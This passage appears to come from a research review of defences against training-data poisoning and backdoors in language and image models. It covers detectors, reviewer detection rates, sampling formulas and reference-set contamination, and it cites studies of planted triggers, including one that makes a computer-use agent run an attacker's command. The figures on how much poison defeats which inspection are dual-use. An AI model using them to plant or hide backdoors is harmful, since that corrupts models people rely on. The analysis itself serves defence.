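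In the main tests, most attacks placed 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files on average. In one test, it also wrongly flagged 40 clean files. A person checking the results of that test would have about 60 files to read, a third of them poisoned, instead of 80,020 files with about one in 4,000 poisoned.

The poisoned files should then be easier to catch, because they would no longer be rare and the reviewer would know which fault to look for. Gao, Quan and colleagues didn't test this with people, but they found that removing the files CodeTracer had flagged cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less.

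All of this depends on someone noticing and reporting the insecure code, which many of the developers in the earlier experiment would not have done. Someone could also submit a false report to make clean files look poisoned. Gao, Quan and colleagues suggest having a person review reports to guard against this.

### Released models without their training data

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't search its training data, but may be able to compare it with the original model. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses this comparison to look for attacks that insert chosen content whenever a model performs a particular task. For example, a model might keep mentioning Guatemala when asked for a short poem.

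The method gives the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts from 141 tasks and picks the three tasks on which their predictions differ most. It then collects answers from both models and searches for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the original's.

The researchers tested the method on 108 poisoned models, each trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. It detected the poisoning and identified the correct task in 56 of them. In many of the other 52, the attack had largely failed. Among the 53 models that produced the attacker's content at least 60% of the time, the method identified the correct task in 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

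Comparison with the original model keeps false alarms low. In tests where the researchers supplied the correct task, leaving out this comparison raised the number of poisoned models detected from 64 to 107, but it also produced false alarms in 96 of 430 tests on clean models, up from none. Checking every task instead of three also caused false alarms, flagging 21 of the 30 clean models.

A person could quickly dismiss some of these alarms. The clean model that the method flagged kept using "make sure" when summarising dialogues, which looks like a harmless habit. A reviewer would have more trouble with a poisoned model whose planted word was "Birds". The method missed this attack because the original model also wrote about birds in its poems, and a person reading the poisoned model's poems would have little reason to object.

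The auditor also has to test the task that was poisoned. When the researchers removed that task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

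## What the detection rates imply for residual risk

Reviewers only have to catch enough poisoned samples that the rest can't change the model. The residual risk therefore depends on both how many samples they miss and how many an attack needs.

### How little poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of a language model's training data. Researchers used to express the amount of poison needed as a share, such as 0.1%. By that measure, larger models would be safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to supply more poisoned documents.

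The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and trained three models for each combination. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred tokens of gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

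The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

In fine-tuning, too, an attack's success depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues taught a finished model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found in *SilentCall* that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data.

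The figure of 250 poisoned documents can't be assumed to apply to every attack, because Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and didn't check whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behaviour, in which a model that operates a computer runs an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token collection, over 200 times as many tokens as in the 250 documents, then put the models through clean assistant training. They ran each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the attack succeeded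 on 92.7% of prompts for a 4-billion-parameter model, but on only 13.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rates were 10.5% and 2.1%, respectively.

Larger models learned the backdoor more readily from the same data, which is bad for defenders. The largest model also ran the command occasionally when the poison rate was only 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used.

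Some damage depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text as that share, ε, rises. The loss of quality roughly followed Cεᵃ, where C and a are constants for a given model and length of training. If reviewers cut ε to a tenth of its original value, the damage falls to 1% of its original level when a is 2, 10% when a is 1, and 32% when a is 0.5.

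Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a would normally be 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with the poison rate, because a small shift away from the best settings does almost no harm at first. In the models they trained, the exponents weren't whole numbers and varied with model size and training time. Any amount of poisoned data does some of this kind of harm, but each poisoned sample that a reviewer removes reduces it a little.

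### Finding one poisoned document by sampling

Since nobody can read a whole web-scale collection, suppose reviewers read a random sample and hope to raise an alarm. Let p be the poison rate, d the detection rate and n the number of documents they read. The chance that any one document is both poisoned and caught is pd, so the chance that they find nothing is

(1 − pd)ⁿ.

If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, reviewers who read 10,000 documents will find no poisoned ones about 98% of the time. This assumes they recognize 90% of the poisoned documents they read, which is close to the rate professional inspectors achieved with wrong labels on small photographs.

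They would need to read about 3 ÷ (pd) documents, or 1.33 million, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one poisoned document. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.) At 30 seconds each, this would take one person about five and a half years of full-time work. A large developer could pay for that, although 30 seconds is only enough time to skim most documents.

By the same formula, if the reviewers read 10,000 documents and find no poison, they can rule out only poison rates above 3 ÷ (nd), or about one in 3,000, with 95% confidence. The full collection could still contain about 33,000 poisoned documents, over 130 times the number that worked in the experiments.

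These results depend on several assumptions, most of which make sampling look more effective than it is. The 90% detection rate comes from labelled pictures, and web text has no labels to check. People also report fewer targets when targets are rare. If the detection rate fell to 61%, the rate estimated for label-feature attacks from a comparison with baggage screening, the reviewers would need to read about 2 million documents.

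A reviewer who notices a poisoned document also has to recognise the tampering. Anyone would notice several hundred tokens of gibberish, but web collections contain a lot of garbled text, and a reviewer might attribute it to a faulty download. If reviewers identify tampering in only a share c of the poisoned documents they notice, the useful detection rate falls from d to cd. If c is one in ten, they would have to read 13 million documents.

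Another assumption is that misses are independent. If nine attacks in ten use a trigger that reviewers always notice, and the rest use one they never notice, the average detection rate is still 90%. But reading 1.33 million documents then leaves a 13% chance of finding nothing instead of 5%, and reading more could not bring that chance below 10%.

The formula holds however the attacker distributes the poison. A random sample of documents is just as likely to include a poisoned one when all 250 come from one website as when they come from many. But reviewers who pick a few websites at random and read everything on them could easily miss that site.

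### Removing poison by reading everything

With a smaller dataset, reviewers can read every sample and remove what they flag. If K samples are poisoned and reviewers detect each with probability d, K(1 − d) remain on average.

Suppose an attack needs 250 poisoned samples to get past inspection. At the 91.67% detection rate inspectors achieved for wrong labels, the attacker would have to plant about 3,000 samples (250 ÷ 0.0833). At 14%, inspectors' highest average detection rate against feature-only attacks, 291 would be enough. Because the number of samples that escape detection varies, these totals give the attacker only about an even chance of getting 250 through. For a 95% chance at the 91.67% detection rate, the attacker would need to plant about 3,300.

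If an attacker planted only 250 samples, about 21 would get past the inspectors who catch wrong labels, well below the 100 that failed in the experiments. The inspectors facing feature-only poison would miss about 215, and nobody has tested whether that is enough for an attack to succeed.

An attacker can need much more effort than K suggests, because most of what people post online never reaches a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that about 0.13% of planted material would survive collection and automatic filtering. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant material on about 190,000 web pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final collection, and on about 2.3 million pages to get 3,000. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages for 250 documents and describes this as achievable with automated posting.

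For pictures, we can combine inspection and attack results because both are available for CIFAR-10. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, counted how many poisoned pictures a backdoor needs in that collection, and Zeng and colleagues took the photographs for their inspectors from it. The last two columns below show what would happen if inspectors with those miss rates reviewed all 50,000 training pictures.

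| What the inspector sees | Poison that must survive | Attack success | Miss rate | Poison planted | Poison flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patch and a wrong label | 5 | 69% | 10.8% | 46 | 41 |
| A patch and a wrong label | 20 | 99% | 10.8% | 185 | 165 |
| A patch and the correct label | 750 | 60% | 86% | 872 | 122 |

Even if inspectors catch 41 of 46 poisoned pictures, the remaining five could give the attacker a backdoor that works more than two-thirds of the time. In the last row, inspectors miss most of the poisoned pictures, but the attack needs so many that they still flag 122. That row may understate their performance, because the 86% miss rate is an average over feature-only attacks, and a patch is easier to see than most of those triggers.

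### Why more poison makes an alarm more likely

An attacker can beat a good filter by planting more poisoned documents, but each additional document makes the attack more likely to be discovered. If the attacker plants 3,000 documents instead of 250 in the collection of 100 million, reviewers who read a random sample of 10,000 have a 24% chance of catching at least one, up from about 2%. For a 95% chance, they would need to read about 110,000 documents, down from 1.33 million.

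In a full review, the reviewers would flag about 2,750 of the 3,000 poisoned samples. Suppose the people who follow up have only a 1 in 100 chance of recognising each flagged sample as tampered with. If their judgements are independent, the chance that they miss all 2,750 is less than one in a billion.

The attacker who needs to plant only 291 samples is much safer. Reviewers would flag about 41 of them, and at the same rate of recognition, there is a 66% chance that nobody would recognise any of the 41 as poisoned. The 41 would also be hard to pick out from the other flagged samples, because reviewers flag 9% of clean samples as well as 14% of poisoned ones.

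Lukas and Kerschbaum describe a related trade-off between how robust an attack is and how hard it is to detect in the trained model. They call an attack robust if the backdoor still works after a defender tries to repair the model with a small set of trusted pictures. They measure detectability by how often a detector rates a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The detector looks for a pattern that changes the model's answers, so no person has to inspect the training data.

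The patch attack on CIFAR-10 had a detectability of 56% with five poisoned images and 80% with 20. Adding more made little difference. More poisoned images also made the backdoor harder to remove. Repairing a model with 10 poisoned images in its training data lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by about one percentage point, compared with nearly two points for a model with 2,000.

An attacker who plants extra poison to get past reviewers therefore gets a more durable backdoor, but one that is easier to detect after training. Lukas and Kerschbaum found no poisoning attack that was both robust and hard to detect. They did find one when the attacker controlled the training process, which reviewing the data could not prevent. I found no later study that repeated these measurements.

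The trade-off is weaker for attacks that use the fewest pictures. An attack with five pictures succeeded 69% of the time, while the detector did only slightly better than guessing. A defender who suspected nothing could still repair the model as a precaution, though this would slightly reduce its accuracy.

### How many flags are false

Rare poison also creates extra work, because nearly everything that reviewers flag is clean. With the same symbols as before, precision is

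pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f),

where f is the false positive rate. The table below applies this to a million documents, 250 of them poisoned. It uses the inspectors' rates and those of Telltale, the detector that Gao and colleagues built to find unusual patterns in training loss. The inspectors' rates come from photographs and most of Telltale's from pictures, so the results only illustrate what would happen if the same rates held for documents.

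| Who flags | Detection rate | False positive rate | Poisoned flagged | Clean flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, wrong labels | 91.67% | 9.13% | 229 | 91,277 | 0.25% |
| Inspectors, feature-only poison | 14% | 9.13% | 35 | 91,277 | 0.04% |
| Telltale | 95.52% | 0.61% | 239 | 6,098 | 3.8% |
| Telltale, then inspectors for wrong labels | 87.6% | 0.06% | 219 | 557 | 28% |
| Telltale, then inspectors for feature-only poison | 13.4% | 0.06% | 33 | 557 | 5.7% |

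Inspectors who catch over nine in ten wrong labels would flag about 91,500 documents, and only one in 400 of those would be poisoned. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, inspectors could wrongly flag no more than about one clean document in 4,400.

A developer who removed everything flagged would lose about 9% of the collection. That may not matter much, provided the reviewers don't systematically discard unusual kinds of writing such as dialect or poetry. But if the flags are meant to raise an alarm, someone has to investigate them, and few investigators would stay attentive through hundreds of false flags for each real one.

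The last two rows assume that inspectors are no more likely to flag a clean document that Telltale has flagged than any other clean document. If both tend to flag unusual writing, more clean documents would remain after both stages, and precision would be lower. The two-stage process also misses any poisoned document that either Telltale or the inspectors fail to flag.

The table's false positive rate for the inspectors alone is probably too high. The baggage-screening comparison suggested a lower detection rate of 61% and a lower false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, the inspectors would flag about 10,000 items, 1.5% of them poisoned. Telltale's false positive rate in the table may be too low. It rose to 1.24% when Gao and colleagues ran the detector on entirely clean data, and at that rate its precision would be 1.9%.

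Telltale's detection rate seems to depend less on how rare the poisoned samples are. When Gao and colleagues reduced the poison rate from 5% to 0.5%, the detection rate for a patch trigger fell only from 99.45% to 98.30%. The lowest poison rate they tested for any attack was 0.05%, twice the rate in this example.

### A second reviewer

Adding a second reviewer can reduce misses. If two reviewers each miss a share m of the poisoned samples and their misses are independent, a share m² gets past both. For wrong labels, this would cut the miss rate from 8.33% to 0.69%, and the attacker would have to plant about 36,000 samples instead of 3,000 for 250 to survive.

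If the two reviewers have similar training and instructions, the best case is that their misses are independent. If they find the same samples difficult, the share that both miss is m² + rm(1 − m), where m is each reviewer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. At r = 0.5, both reviewers miss 4.5% of the samples, and the attacker needs about 5,500 samples. At r = 1, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

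Zeng and colleagues had three people inspect each dataset, but the average detection rates don't show how often two of them missed the same photograph. Their misses seem likely to be somewhat correlated, because a faint trigger is hard for anyone to see. At least 13 of the 15 functions with changed variable names went undetected by all three engineers.

A second reviewer adds little protection against feature-only poison, even if the two reviewers' misses are independent. If each reviewer misses 86% of the poisoned examples, 74% would get past both, which raises the number of examples an attacker must plant from 291 to only 338.

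The reviewers also need a rule for when they disagree. The table below is based on the earlier example of a million documents, 250 of them poisoned. It uses the rates for wrong labels and assumes that reviewers' errors are independent.

| Rule | Poisoned flagged | Clean flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 229 | 91,277 | 0.25% |
| Flag if either reviewer objects | 248 | 174,220 | 0.14% |
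| Flag only if both object | 210 | 8,334 | 2.5% |

The "either" rule suits filtering, where missing a poisoned document does far more harm than discarding a clean one. The "both" rule suits an alarm, because it produces less than a tenth as many flags and misses few poisoned documents. If the reviewers make all the same mistakes, each rule gives the same result as a single reviewer.

### Contaminated reference sets

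A few missed samples matter most when a defender uses the approved data to check everything else. One poisoned reference image was enough to disable the detector that Zeng and colleagues tested. Varying amounts of contamination also weakened four other defences.

| What the defence does | Poison in the reference set | Result with a clean set | Result with the contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells poisoned models from clean ones (guessing gives 50%) | 10 of 1,000 | 99.92% | 62.78% |
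| Removes a backdoor, first method (attack success afterwards) | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| Removes a backdoor, second method (attack success afterwards) | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Trains despite wrong labels (accuracy) | 20 of 100 | 91.18% | 81.84% |

The second method for removing a backdoor worked better than the first when the reference set was clean, but poisoned samples in that set weakened it much more. Zeng and colleagues explain that both methods add a suspected trigger to some reference samples and retrain the model to ignore it. The second adds the trigger to fewer samples, so a handful of poisoned ones can outweigh the correction.

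If a share q of the approved data is poisoned, a random reference set of n samples is clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If 1% of a purchased dataset were poisoned, a random set of 100 samples would have a 37% chance of being clean without any inspection. After inspectors removed everything they flagged, the chance would rise to about 91% if the poison consisted of wrong labels, but only to 39% if it was feature-only.

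When poison is very rare, a defender hardly needs inspection to build a clean reference set. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 99.975% chance of being entirely clean. Contaminated reference sets are therefore mainly a problem when the dataset contains a lot of poison or the selection isn't random. For example, a defender who picks the cleanest-looking examples could favour poison that an attacker has made to look ideal.

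### Reading the right documents first

Reviewers can improve on a random sample if they know which documents are more likely to be poisoned. Suppose software ranks the documents by how suspicious they look, and the top share s contains a share g of the poison. Documents in that top share are L = g ÷ s times as likely to be poisoned as a random one, so Lp replaces p in the sampling formula.

*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) ranked 6,970 training examples, 50 of them poisoned, in two ways. When they were ranked by perplexity, a reader who inspected the first 622 would have seen 18 of the poisoned examples, about 4 times as many as expected in a random sample of that size. When they were ranked by similarity to inputs containing the trigger, the first 1,555 included 42 of the poisoned examples, about 3.8 times as many as expected in a random sample. The second ranking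 is useful only to someone who already knows the trigger.

A poor ranking can find less poison than random selection. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) ranked examples by training loss, highest first. With a model that had not yet trained on the data, removing half of the poison meant removing 22.4% of the examples, so L was about 2.2. With a model that had gone through the data six times, it meant removing 53.2%, slightly more than random removal would have required, because the model had learned the poisoned examples too well for their loss to stand out. No later repeat of either ranking test was found.

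Records of where data came from can help in the same way. If they allow reviewers to rule out 90% of a collection, all the poison must be in the remaining 10%, and L is 10. The table shows how many documents reviewers would have to read for a 95% chance of catching a poisoned document in the collection of 100 million.

| Method | Change in the formula | Documents to read |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | none | 1.33 million |
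| A ranking with L = 4 | p becomes 4p | 333,000 |
| Records that rule out 90% of the collection | p becomes 10p | 133,000 |

Both estimates of improvement are optimistic. The ranking results come from data with a poison rate of about 0.7%, and nobody has shown that ranking works as well when one document in 400,000 is poisoned. The records help only if the sources cleared using them are clean. If an attacker has broken into one of those sources, reviewers will never look at the poison.

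Once reviewers confirm that one document is malicious, records also let them remove everything from the same source, including poison they would never have recognised. Suppose an attacker spreads 290 poisoned documents evenly over 29 sources, and reviewers catch 14% of them. If reviewers remove a source after one confirmed catch, each source has a 0.86¹⁰, or 22%, chance of escaping, so about 64 poisoned documents survive. If they remove only the documents they catch, about 249 survive.

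Reviewers need to confirm a flag before removing its source. If they removed a source after a single unconfirmed flag, a false positive rate of 9.13% would lead them to discard about 62% of the clean sources with ten documents each.

### Testing reviewers with planted samples

All of these formulas require a detection rate, and published rates come from different reviewers examining different data. A manager can measure a team's own rate by planting known poisoned examples in its normal work.

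A moderate number of planted samples gives a usable estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers catch 27 of 30, the rate is plausibly between 74% and 97%, and they would need to read between 1.2 and 1.6 million documents for a 95% chance of catching a poisoned one. If they catch 59 of 59, the manager can be 95% confident that the rate is at least 95%.

Planted samples also let reviewers estimate how many poisoned samples remain after a full review. If reviewers find x real poisoned samples at a detection rate of d, about x(1 − d) ÷ d are left. Nine real finds would suggest that one remains at a detection rate of 90%, or about 55 at a rate of 14%.

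This estimate is too low if the real poison is harder to see than the planted samples. The planted samples also make poison less rare, which may make reviewers more alert. If so, the measured detection rate applies only while the tests continue.
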